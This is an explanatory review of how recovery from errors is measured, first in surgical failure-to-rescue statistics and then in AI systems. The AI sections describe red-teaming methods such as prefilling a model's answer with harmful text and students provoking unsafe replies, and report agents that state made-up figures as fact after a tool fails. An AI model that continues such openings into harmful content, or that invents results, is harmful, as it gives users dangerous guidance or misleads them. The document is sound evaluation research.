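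Detecting more complications can also be a sign of better care. Brooke and colleagues (2012) compared US hospitals by how fully they reported following 27 recommended safety practices. A summary from Dartmouth reports that 273 of the 658 hospitals followed them fully. Hospitals that complied detected more complications but had lower failure-to-rescue rates. Schwappach and colleagues, who cite the study, take this to suggest that complication rates depend partly on how closely hospitals look for them, and that failure to rescue may be a better measure of performance.

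The study supports the point about complication rates but is weaker evidence about failure to rescue, because finding more mild complications would produce the same pattern even if rescue were no better. The death rate among all surgical patients helps distinguish the two explanations, since extra diagnoses don't change it. If the hospital that detects more complications also has a lower death rate among equally ill patients, its care is probably better, though the improvement could come from prevention as well as rescue.

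Recording bias can also make a hospital look worse. Schwappach and colleagues suggest that university hospitals may record mainly severe complications, which would raise their failure rates. Smaller hospitals may miss a complication when a patient deteriorates and dies quickly. PSI 04 doesn't use Silber's rule of counting such deaths as failures, so the measure omits them and the hospital's rate falls. In the 61 hospitals, 55% of all surgical deaths followed a listed complication, with a range of 31% to 89%, apparently between hospitals. Differences in patients may explain some of that range, but differences in recording could explain much of it.

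An earlier Swiss review checked 100 cases that PSI 04 had flagged and confirmed 82 of them in the medical records. In two thirds of the wrongly flagged cases, the patient already had the condition on arrival. This kind of check can find complications that were flagged by mistake, but not those that PSI 04 missed. The Swiss researchers acknowledge that hospital data cannot reliably separate differences in coding, illness and quality of care.

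### How definitions change the result

Even with perfect records, the failure rate depends on which complications and deaths count. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* found that 295 studies used 131 different complications between them, with a median of 10 per study. A list that includes mild complications gives a lower failure rate than a list of severe ones. About nine of the 38 recent studies in that review did not clearly state the period in which complications counted.

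The failure rate also depends on when and where deaths are counted. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with a complication die within 30 days, three of them after leaving the hospital. The rate is 10% if all deaths within 30 days are included and 7% if only deaths in the hospital are. A hospital could also lower its in-hospital rate by discharging dying patients sooner.

*Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* (Uramatsu, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from studies with similar definitions. Some used the Clavien–Dindo scale, on which grade III means the complication required surgery or another invasive procedure.

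| Deaths counted | Complications counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 90 days | Grade III or worse | 13.2% |
| In the hospital or within 30 days | Grade III or worse | 10.3% |
| Within 30 days | "Serious" or "major" by other criteria | 7.4% |

The definitions probably explain only part of these differences, because each row covers different patients. The studies behind the first row alone reported rates from 2.0% to 21.9%.

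A shared definition makes comparison easier. Schwappach and colleagues compare their result with PSI 04 rates of 15.2% in the United States and 22.6% in Belgium, and conclude that Swiss and US hospitals are broadly similar at preventing these deaths. However, the three countries may record complications differently.

### Why the United States replaced PSI 04

Critics objected to the cases included in PSI 04, a measure from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It covers some bedside procedures that surgeons often don't perform, such as bronchoscopy (examining the airways with a camera). This makes it an odd measure of surgical quality, but the Swiss researchers reply that it can still show how well a hospital responds when a patient deteriorates.

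A more serious objection is that patients already had some of the complications when they arrived. The hospital did not cause these, and they may be most common at hospitals that treat the sickest people. A review of records at one US trauma center confirmed only 6 of 11 flagged cases, and just one showed an opportunity to improve care. Another review confirmed every flagged case, so PSI 04's accuracy may vary a lot between hospitals.

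The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, had a different objection to PSI 04. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that promotes hospital safety, reports that CMS thought the measure mixed patients at very high risk of death with patients at very low risk. Leapfrog had asked for an additional measure covering the most vulnerable patients if PSI 04 ended. CMS did not add one, and replied that its new measure reduces the problem of mixed risks. Mixing risks is acceptable if the risk adjustment is good enough, but it has to account for differences as large as those in the Swiss death rates, which ranged from 5% after a clot to 29% after shock.

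CMS's *Hospital IQR Program* (2024) describes the replacement, the "Thirty-day Risk-Standardized Death Rate among Surgical Inpatients with Complications". It uses validated death data to count deaths within 30 days, including those after discharge, so hospitals can't improve their rates by discharging dying patients. The measure also covers complications that began in the hospital, which should reduce the problem of conditions patients had on arrival. The data include people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. But the measure still relies on insurance claims to identify complications, so recording bias remains.

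In December 2024, CMS (2024) still abbreviated its failure-to-rescue measure as FTR. It now uses ISCMR, for Inpatient Surgical Complications Mortality Rate. CMS's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Measures for the FY 2028 Payment Update* (2026) lists the measure as required. CMS's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026), issued in August, includes it in the results patients can see on Medicare's website for comparing hospitals, with an update scheduled for October 2026. The website rates each hospital as better than, no different from or worse than the national rate.

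Hospitals have reason to change their record-keeping in response to the measure. Murphy, in *New CMS claims-based surgical quality measure is in effect; are you ready?*, an article on a consultancy's website, warned them that data they were already reporting would affect their payments from October 2026. The warning suggests that hospitals will change their records, but it doesn't prove that any have. Besides recording more mild complications, hospitals could improve their results by recording patients' other illnesses more fully, which raises the number of expected deaths.

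### Too few patients to judge

CMS does not rate hospitals that have fewer than 25 eligible discharges for the new measure. Even with 25 patients, a test can reliably detect only large differences from the average. If the average failure rate were 10%, a hospital's true rate would have to be about a third for the test to reliably detect the difference.

de Graaff, Hendriks and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery*, calculated how poor a Dutch hospital's results would have to be before statistics could identify it. Dutch hospitals that operate on the liver must remove part of it in at least 20 patients a year. Those that operate on the pancreas must do at least 20 pancreatoduodenectomies a year, an operation that removes the head of the pancreas and part of the intestine. The researchers took two years at this minimum, or 40 operations, and looked for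 the failure rate at which a test would have an 80% chance of showing that a hospital was worse than average.

| Operation | National failure rate | Rate needed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Minor liver resection | 5.4% | 17.9% |
| Major liver resection | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Pancreatoduodenectomy | 7.5% | 22.9% |
| Removal of the left part of the pancreas | 3.1% | 15.0% |

The true thresholds are probably higher. The calculation appears to treat all 40 operations as cases, but the failure rate includes only patients with a major complication. After a pancreatoduodenectomy, 36% of patients have one, or about 14 out of 40. With 14 patients, the same method gives a threshold of about 37% instead of 22.9%, which is roughly five deaths where one would be expected.

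The plain death rate would show a difference only if deaths after pancreatoduodenectomy rose from 2.7% to 14.2%. With the usual share of complications, that is a failure-to-rescue rate of about 39%. Failure to rescue is therefore slightly more sensitive, as Silber's group argued, but neither measure could reliably identify a hospital where patients die at twice the normal rate.

Small numbers of patients also produce extreme results. Hospitals' failure rates after major liver resection ranged from 0% to 100%, and half of the hospitals did nine or fewer of these operations in 2021. Colon cancer surgery is more common, and the Dutch study of teaching hospitals did find significant differences between hospitals for that operation. Over four years, nine hospitals had failure rates below the national average of 12.2% and three had rates above it.

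de Graaff and colleagues recommend comparing hospitals on major complications, or on "textbook outcomes", which require successful surgery without a serious complication, a long stay or a readmission. These measures need fewer operations to show a meaningful difference because the events are more common. But Silber's group advised against judging hospitals on complications, since the rates may depend more on patients and record-keeping than on care. Measuring complications more precisely would not solve that problem.

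A hospital can't create complications to enlarge its sample, as an AI developer can by provoking errors in a test. It can also combine several years of data, though the results may then describe care that has since changed. de Graaff and colleagues consider two or three years reasonable. The Swiss study used five years and still had to leave out 82 of its 143 hospitals. Those 82 had about 26 patients with a listed complication each, and 9.1% of these patients died, half the rate at the larger hospitals. The smaller hospitals may have had healthier patients, or they may have sent their sickest patients elsewhere, since PSI 04 excludes patients who are transferred out.

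## Chat models that turn unsafe and then recover

A chat model can start an unsafe answer and break off partway through, or finish it and go back to refusing later in the conversation. Researchers have measured both, but recovery within an answer is easier to measure well because a tester can create the error on purpose.

### Supplying an unsafe opening

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A tester who controls the input can therefore write the opening of an answer, mark it as the model's own words and let the model continue. For example, if the request is for an insulting letter, the tester supplies the first sentence, and the model then either continues the letter or stops.

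Every trial begins with an error, so the error rate E is 100% by design. The share of trials that end badly, U = E × (1 − R), is then 1 − R, which depends only on the recovery rate R. All models can also start from the same openings, so they have the same mix of errors. But the test can't measure how often a model would have started the letter on its own.

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, built an early test of this kind from 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. They gave ten open models the first 10 tokens of each answer, then the first 20, and so on up to 80. Each model wrote 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens for every opening, and another language model judged whether each continuation turned away from the harmful content. The average share that did ranged from 10% to 96% across models. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Within the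 Qwen2 family, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 85% and the one with 72 billion scored 18%.

Some models were less likely to stop after a longer opening. Others, such as Llama2-Chat, became less likely to stop as the opening grew, then more likely. Xu and colleagues suggest that more harmful text may make the problem easier to recognize, or that some models add a warning only after giving all the harmful content. A 32-token window misses such a late warning if the opening is short but can include it if the opening is long. The model would then get credit for recovering after it had already given all the harmful content.

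The same researchers trained two models on pairs of answers, ranking earlier corrections above later ones and fully safe answers above any correction. Llama2-Chat's recovery score rose from 62% to 83%, and the success rate of one automated attack fell from 71% to 39%. Qwen2 7B's recovery score barely changed (85.5% to 86.9%), but the attack's success rate still fell from 67% to 46%. Better recovery, at least as this test measures it, can hardly explain Qwen's drop, so the training probably also made unsafe starts less common.

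Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) went further in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* by removing the unsafe text. They trained models to produce a reset token, after which the software discards everything written so far and the model starts again. On 1,033 test prompts, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 5.2% of the time with ordinary safety training and 1.5% with backtracking. When the testers started the model's answer with text agreeing to the request, backtracking reduced the rate from 85.0% to 2.6%.

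However, the model reset on half of the prompts, while the version without backtracking gave unsafe answers to only one in 20. The researchers conclude that some resets discarded safe text. The model may also have started more unsafe answers because it had learned that it could discard them. The safety scores cover only the final answers, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart or calculate a recovery rate.

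Later methods discard less of the response. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a full reset is wasteful when one sentence in several pages is unsafe, so its method lets the model go back to any point and write a replacement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and how far to back up.

### Self-ReSET: training on a model's own errors

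An opening that someone else wrote may not resemble a model's own mistakes, so *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected unsafe openings from the model during training. The study used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. It defines an error as a passage of unsafe reasoning and a recovery as a safe final answer after that passage.

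The training used 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. A separate guard model labeled each token of the model's reasoning. If the guard flagged two tokens in a row, the software cut the reasoning at the first flagged token and stored everything up to that point. The model then made 16 attempts to continue from each stored opening. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended in a safe answer to a harmful prompt, or a safe and helpful answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The training made the successful attempts more likely. The store held only 256 openings and dropped the oldest first, so that the openings reflected the model's current errors.

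The researchers compared this with the same kind of reinforcement learning without stored openings, and with RECAP, a method that used unsafe openings prepared in advance. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests disguised as innocent or complicated ones, taken from the WildJailbreak test set.

| Training | DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
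| None | 51.9% | 51.2% | 44.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 29.5% | 12.2% | 17.2% |
| Openings prepared in advance | 25.1% | 7.0% | 19.8% |
| Self-ReSET | 8.7% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

After Self-ReSET, the models still answered 96% to 98% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. Their mathematics scores also held up. Self-ReSET's advantage was smaller on plainly harmful requests, where some other methods did slightly better for DeepSeek-Qwen-7B.

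These are unrecovered harm rates, so they don't show whether the models recovered more often or made fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a recovery rate, the share of flagged reasoning that still led to a safe answer, which was higher with Self-ReSET than with either alternative. But this comparison depends heavily on the guard. When its flags on 2,935 passages of reasoning were checked against the language model GPT-4o's labels, the guard had missed 904 unsafe passages and wrongly flagged 104 safe ones. About 94% of its flags were correct, but mainly because most of the passages were unsafe. The counts imply that only about 340 were safe, and that the guard flagged roughly 30% of those.

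False alarms inflate the recovery rate, because safe reasoning normally leads to a safe answer. The effect is largest for models that reason unsafely least often. Suppose two models each recover from 20% of their unsafe reasoning, but one reasons unsafely on 500 of 1,000 prompts and the other on 100. The guard catches 65% of unsafe reasoning and wrongly flags 10% of safe reasoning, all of which ends in safe answers.

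| | 500 errors | 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 325 | 65 |
| Flagged errors followed by recovery | 65 | 13 |
| False alarms | 50 | 90 |
| Measured recovery rate | 31% | 66% |

The second model appears more than twice as good at recovery as the first, although the two recover equally well. A high recovery rate after training could therefore be partly due to better prevention.

Supplied openings largely avoid this problem. The researchers took unsafe reasoning that the models had produced on WildJailbreak and made each version continue from it, apparently using the same passages for every version of a given model. The table shows how often the final answer was safe when the model continued from 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning and when it continued from the whole passage.

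| Training | DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14%, 8% | 18%, 13% | 8%, 3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 31%, 12% | 53%, 22% | 57%, 41% |
| Openings prepared in advance | 39%, 15% | 72%, 41% | 60%, 41% |
| Self-ReSET | 75%, 40% | 82%, 63% | 88%, 81% |

This is the best evidence that Self-ReSET improves recovery itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as stable across lengths, which is fair for Qwen3-8B, but DeepSeek-Qwen-7B lost nearly half of its score on the full passages. Recovery was also much weaker when the supplied reasoning hid the harmful purpose among harmless steps. In those cases, the two DeepSeek models reached 23.5% and 37% with Self-ReSET, although no other method got above 10.5%.

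Training for recovery may also prevent errors. The researchers give one example, which shows that this can happen but not how often. The prompt asks for a news article about a supposed secret recording of a politician. The model without this training plans the article from the start and invents the details. The trained model considers the ethics of the request and refuses, and its reasoning never becomes unsafe.

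The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from recovery and how much from prevention. If training had changed only recovery, unsafe answers would have fallen in proportion to failed recoveries. For DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, failed recoveries from the 50-token openings fell from 86.3% to 25.2%. That would cut unsafe answers from 51.9% to 15.2%, but the actual rate was 8.7%. The same calculation predicts 11.2% for DeepSeek-Llama-8B, where the actual rate was 5.4%, and 5.9% for Qwen3-8B, where it was 4.9%. This suggests unsafe reasoning became about half as common in the two DeepSeek models and changed little in Qwen3-8B. The estimate assumes that the supplied openings were as hard to recover from as the models' ordinary errors. If they were harder, recovery explains more of the improvement and prevention less. Counting unsafe passages before and after training,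 with a more accurate guard, would be a better test.

### Recovery later in a conversation

A model that has given an unsafe answer may still return to safe behavior when the user continues. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied this at Sapienza University of Rome in *Learning from Mistakes*. They gave 48 master's students two hours to provoke unsafe answers from Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly for Italian. After removing near-duplicates and tasks that didn't fit their categories of harm, they had 597 conversations.

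An automatic judge labeled every user message and every reply as safe (0) or unsafe (1). Plotting these labels turn by turn gives a "safety trajectory." A recovery is the first safe reply after an unsafe one. It is "absolute" if all later replies are safe and "temporary" if the model becomes unsafe again. Misalignment length is the number of turns the model stays unsafe before recovering, and recovery duration is the number of turns it then stays safe.

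For example, if the replies in a conversation are labeled 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the model recovers twice. The first recovery comes after two unsafe replies and lasts two turns, so it is temporary. The second comes after one unsafe reply and lasts until the conversation ends.

The researchers used two versions of the same judge, Llama Guard 3, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

| | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
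|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe reply | 202 | 193 |
| Of these, conversations with a recovery | 87 (43%) | 66 (34%) |
| Conversations with several recoveries | 19 | 5 |
| Average misalignment length | 1.63 turns | 2.14 turns |
| Average recovery duration | 3.69 turns | 2.34 turns |

The paper reports recoveries as a percentage of all 597 conversations (14.6% and 11.1%), which combines the error rate with the recovery rate. With the smaller judge, 33.8% of conversations turned unsafe and 43% of those recovered, which gives 14.6%. A model that never became unsafe would score zero on this measure, the same as a model that always became unsafe and never recovered.

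A model can recover a second time only if it becomes unsafe again after the first recovery, so at least 19 of the 87 recovering conversations included a temporary recovery. The true number is probably higher, since a model can also recover once, become unsafe again and stay unsafe.

### How a judge can create or hide a recovery

Changing the judge lowered the recovery rate from 43% to 34% on the same conversations. It also changed the results for particular kinds of harm. For violent crimes, the smaller judge identified 28 recoveries and the larger one identified 9. Recoveries from hateful content lasted 5.8 turns on average with the smaller judge and 2.3 with the larger. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that models recover better where the rules are explicit, as for violent crime, than where they depend on context, as for privacy. But there are so few cases, and the two judges' results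 differ so much, that the data can't really support ranking kinds of harm by recovery.

A judge's mistakes affect recovery more than they affect a simple count of unsafe replies, because recovery depends on the order of the labels:

| Actual replies | Labels | What the judge gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Creates an error and a recovery |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Creates a temporary recovery |
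| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Hides an error and its recovery |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Makes a lasting recovery look temporary |

A judge's small error rates add up over a long conversation. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe replies, about a quarter of entirely safe ten-reply conversations will appear to contain an unsafe reply followed by a recovery. If it misses 10% of unsafe replies, a model that gives ten unsafe replies in a row will appear to recover about 60% of the time, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent and it catches the first reply.

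The Sapienza judges were much less reliable than that. The smaller judge agreed with human annotators on 77% of conversations and the larger one on 70%, mostly about safe conversations. By these figures, the smaller judge called 34 of every 100 conversations unsafe, and the humans agreed on only about 12 of those. Part of this gap comes from different criteria, since the humans decided whether the attack as a whole had succeeded, whereas the judge flagged a conversation for a single unsafe reply. Still, a substantial share of the 87 recoveries may be false. The researchers call their results preliminary and recommend having people label every turn.

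A judge can be more accurate when "unsafe" is defined narrowly. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scripted conversations with a seriously ill user who intends to treat the illness without a doctor. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave guidance the user could act on, such as a drug, a dose or a way to obtain the medicine. The judge, GPT-4o, matched the agreed verdict of two physicians on 94.3% of replies. The physicians had agreed with each other on 92.2% before discussing their differences. The judge was somewhat lenient. It found unsafe guidance in 264 of 400 conversations, while the physicians found it in 282.

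### Users who stop attacking and conversations that end

Even with perfect labels, a safe reply doesn't always mean the model has recovered, because the user may have changed the subject. A model that has just written racist insults will probably give a safe reply if asked for a pasta recipe, but it might write more insults if asked for them again.

Sorokoletova and colleagues distinguish recoveries that follow an unsafe user message from those that follow a safe one, but their totals combine the two. The distinction matters because only a safe reply to a continued attack is good evidence that the model can resist again. In the conversation they use to illustrate the method, both recoveries followed messages that the judge labeled safe, and the model became unsafe again on the turn after the first recovery.

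An evaluator who relies on the safety label of a user's latest message would sometimes decide that an attack was over when it wasn't. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open models talk to simulated users who pursued one harmful aim through about 50 replies. As the conversations went on, a judge generally labeled more of the users' messages safe, but the models' replies kept getting less safe. The researchers think that earlier requests and concessions may continue to influence the model, and they warn that an innocent-looking message can still pursue the original aim.

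Scripted users avoid this uncertainty. In the medical conversations of Jamil and Schmitt, the user never gives up the plan to self-treat, and every model receives the same three messages. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second reply, 495 were safe at the third, a recovery rate of 20%. Some of these apparent recoveries may still only mean that the question was easier. Among conversations that began safely, 80% turned unsafe at the second reply when the user's question drew a comparison with other people, but only 22% did when the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. Testers could check whether easier questions explain the recoveries by asking the questions in random order.

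A conversation can also end before the model has a chance to recover. The Sapienza students usually moved on to another task once an attack succeeded, so some of the 115 unsafe conversations without a recovery may have ended too soon to show one. The lengths are consistent with this, since conversations with a recovery averaged nearly ten turns, compared with about four across the whole study (2,454 turns in total). If a model has a 30% chance of returning to safety on each further turn, its recovery rate will be 30% when every user stays for one more turn and 83% when every user stays for five. Recovery rates should therefore be reported over a stated number of further turns, as surgical death rates are over a stated number of days.

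Conversations that end early also distort the average recovery duration. If a model stays safe for three turns and the user then leaves, the recovery lasted at least three turns, but the average counts it as exactly three. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they have standard methods for treating those patients' survival times as minimums.

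The simulated users of Salmani and Lewis kept going after the first unsafe reply, which solves the problem of early endings. The share of safe replies fell from between 85% and 100% at the start to between 15% and 44% at the end, depending on the model and the request. But these shares again combine two rates. Let f be the chance that a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one, and r the chance that an unsafe reply is followed by a safe one. If both stay constant, the share of safe replies settles at

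r ÷ (r + f)

The lowest final share, 15%, could come from r = 3% and f = 17%, or from r = 15% and f = 85%. A run of unsafe replies lasts 33 on average in the first case and about 7 in the second. Publishing both rates would show whether a model rarely recovers, or recovers more often but fails again almost immediately.

### How much the user sees before the model stops

Once a user has read unsafe text, a later refusal can't make them forget it, as Jamil and Schmitt point out about their medical conversations. Of their 4,000 conversations, 2,864 contained unsafe guidance at some point, but only 2,122 ended with an unsafe reply. Scoring only the last reply would miss 742 conversations, about a quarter of those in which the user received unsafe guidance.

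Exposure, meaning the amount of unsafe material the user sees before the model stops, therefore needs its own score. Misalignment length in the Sapienza study partly measures this, but the published average covers only conversations in which the model recovered, and some of the 115 in which it never did may have had the greatest exposure. If five conversations recover after one unsafe reply and five continue for ten unsafe replies without recovering, the average is 1 unsafe reply for the conversations that recovered and 5.5 for all ten.

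Within a single answer, a tester can count the unsafe tokens that appear before the model breaks off. This count would distinguish two models that each stop in 80% of trials, one after a sentence and the other after a page. But length is a crude measure, because a long introduction may contain nothing useful, while a drug and its dose fit into a few words. A better score would measure what the user could do with the text. Jamil and Schmitt use an intermediate category for replies that reveal relevant information about medicines without recommending one, and they don't let a warning cancel out usable advice in the same reply. The intermediate category was the hardest to apply and was involved in 69 of the physicians' 94 disagreements, so a finer scale of exposure would probably need more human checking.

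Users' exposure to unsafe text depends on the software as well as the model. In their backtracking study, Zhang and colleagues discarded the unsafe text before returning the answer, which delayed useful text by an average of one second on prompts where the model reset often. If a chat service displays each word as the model writes it, the user may already have read the text that the model discards. Unsafe reasoning does the user no harm if the service keeps it hidden. A service could also hold back the most recent 50 tokens, so that users never see an unsafe passage that the model abandons within 50 tokens. This would reduce exposure without changing the model's recovery rate.

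## Agents whose tools fail

The tools that agents use to book travel or move money sometimes fail. A tester can make a tool fail on purpose so that every agent faces the same fault at a known moment, much as a supplied opening does for chat models. The fault comes from the tool, not the agent, and isn't an unsafe output. Harm follows only if the agent responds badly, for example by paying a bill twice or telling the user something false.

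### Four faults and four scores

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of agents. The tasks use simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service.

| Fault | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message saying the call took too long |
| Missing tool | An error message saying the tool is unavailable |
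| Renamed parameter | An error message rejecting one of the inputs |
| Silent corruption | A normal-looking result with wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% |

Each fault occurs once, partway through the task. Silent corruption changes only what the agent sees, so the underlying records stay correct.

The six models form three pairs, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair has a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before acting, and an ordinary model. Every model attempted each task twice under each fault and twice with no fault, for 240 trials per model. Another 480 trials with the Claude pair tested an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920. In 226 trials the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool, so Kraishan analyzed the other 1,694.

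A separate language model scored whether the agent noticed a fault. It read the tool call, its result and what the agent said next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 trials that both labeled. An agent counted as changing its plan if its next action used a different tool or different inputs. It counted as repeating itself if it called the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault.

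Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the simulated records in exactly the state the same model had left them in during a run without a fault. He used the model's own run as the reference because some models can't finish a task even when every tool works, and comparing the records with the correct answer would count that as a failure to recover. The drawback is that a model can be counted as recovered when it repeats a mistake from its fault-free run, or as not recovered when it does the task better than in that run.

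### Why detection needs a false-alarm rate

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message and 58.8% of the silent ones. Detection rates for the three faults with error messages were within a percentage point of each other. Timeouts and silent corruption occurred at about the same stage of the task, so timing does not explain the difference in how often agents noticed them.

However, agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call had succeeded. A detection rate means little without this figure, since an agent that complained after every call would detect 100% of faults. Some of the 58.8% must be complaints that the agent would have made anyway. If N is the share of faults that agents really notice and F is the false-alarm rate, the measured rate is

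N + (1 − N) × F

Solving for N, the share of faults that agents actually noticed, gives 44% for silent faults and 88% for faults with an error message. This assumes that agents make unfounded complaints equally often with and without a fault.

False alarms also determine whether an agent's warnings are useful. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 calls return a silently wrong value. At Kraishan's rates, the agent would flag about 59 of them, along with about 2,650 good results, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

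In some fault-free trials, a tool returned a genuine error, such as a failed login, and agents acknowledged 90% of these errors. Kraishan left these trials out of the false-alarm rate because the agents were right to acknowledge the errors. Including them would have raised the rate to roughly 40%.

Newer models also recover less often when a tool fails without an error message. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models recovered from temporary faults in 81% of cases with an error message and 28% without one. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% and 18%.

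Those figures come from runs in which the instructions warned the agent that tools might fail and explained how to respond. The warning helped a great deal in some cases, raising Gemini's success rate on tasks with a temporary silent fault from 7% to 43%. Kraishan's one-line instruction to check whether each result was what the agent expected had no effect on how often the agent noticed faults. The longer warning may work better because it is more specific, or the newer models may make better use of it. But Zhu and colleagues used the warning only on tasks that contained a fault, so their results don't show how often a warned agent rejects good data.

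### Reasoning models

Reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family, and changed their plans 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference in detection was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and less certain for the other two families.

Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning helps a model think of alternatives more than it helps it check results. Alternatively, reasoning models may have noticed more faults than the judge could see, because an agent that didn't mention a fault was counted as not noticing it. A reasoning model might work out in its private reasoning that a result is wrong and try something else, which would look like less noticing and more changes of plan.

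Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran a cleaner test by comparing the same four models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Removing the reasoning left the share of correct answers unchanged but raised the share of wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact from 17.3% to 25.6%. The increase occurred in every model and with every kind of fault. Reasoning itself is therefore unlikely to stop agents from noticing faults, though training a model to reason at length could have other effects.

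### Does noticing a fault help?

In Kraishan's data, agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of trials where they didn't. Taken at face value, this means that noticing a fault did not help agents recover, although it presumably should.

The comparison is misleading because agents noticed some kinds of fault more than others, and the kinds also differed in how often agents recovered:

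| Fault | Noticed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Based on these rates, about two thirds of the unnoticed faults were silent corruptions, which had the highest recovery rate. Missing tools, which had the lowest recovery rate, made up 23% of the noticed faults but only 10% of the unnoticed ones. If noticing made no difference, this mix of faults would give recovery rates of about 55% for noticed faults and 58% for unnoticed ones. The actual rates were equal, so noticing must have been associated with better recovery, which the difference in mix offset. The kind of fault is a confounder, like the type of repair in the bicycle shops.

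Kraishan therefore used a statistical model that compares faults of the same kind, such as timeouts with timeouts. The odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed the fault as when it didn't. If agents recovered from half of the faults they missed, they would recover from 60% of those they noticed.

The mix of faults can explain only about three points of that ten-point gap. The statistical model also accounts for the similarity between trials on the same task, which gives more weight to comparisons within a task. Differences between tasks are probably responsible for the rest.

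The choice of model is another confounder. The ordinary Claude model detected 88% of faults and recovered in 68% of trials, compared with 83% and 42% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. Part of Claude's advantage in recovery comes from its consistency. Two of its fault-free runs on the same task ended in the same state 84% of the time, compared with 42% for DeepSeek, so its runs were more likely to match the reference whether or not it had detected a fault.

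When Kraishan held the model fixed as well, the odds ratio fell to 1.29, which would raise a recovery rate of 50% to 56%. If noticing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Noticing may help, but these data can't establish it. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because the faults that are easiest to notice may also be the easiest to fix. A tester could avoid this problem by telling the agent about the fault in a random half of the trials.

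### What a matching end state can show

For most faults, the recovery rates in the table are close to the rate at which two fault-free runs match. Across all six models, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Measured against that baseline, a timeout lowered success by less than 4 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. The drop would appear to be 40 points if fault-free runs were assumed to match every time. The effects of silent corruption and, in Kraishan's main analysis, renamed parameters were also within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered success.

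This variation also makes any benefit from noticing a fault harder to detect. Even an agent that handled every fault perfectly would match its reference run only about 63% of the time, so a real difference in recovery would look smaller than it is.

Depending on the fault, between 12.5% and 22.2% of trials met Kraishan's definition of repetition. This repetition was mostly harmless, since the agent usually changed the inputs between calls. Fewer than 2% of trials contained three identical calls in a row.

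Silent corruption seems to do little damage by this measure, even though agents missed 41% of it. But the measure covers only the records, so it doesn't count cases where an agent tells a customer the wrong account balance and the records end up as they would have without the fault.

Kaynar and colleagues looked for this kind of harm by grading the agent's final answer. Their four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server, and faced nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

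| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or an honest report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

After partial results, agents recovered far more often than after denied permissions, but they also misled the user far more often. A recovery rate based on correct answers would show only the first difference. An agent that admits it couldn't get the data would score the same as one that makes up a figure, although the user would know to look elsewhere only in the first case.

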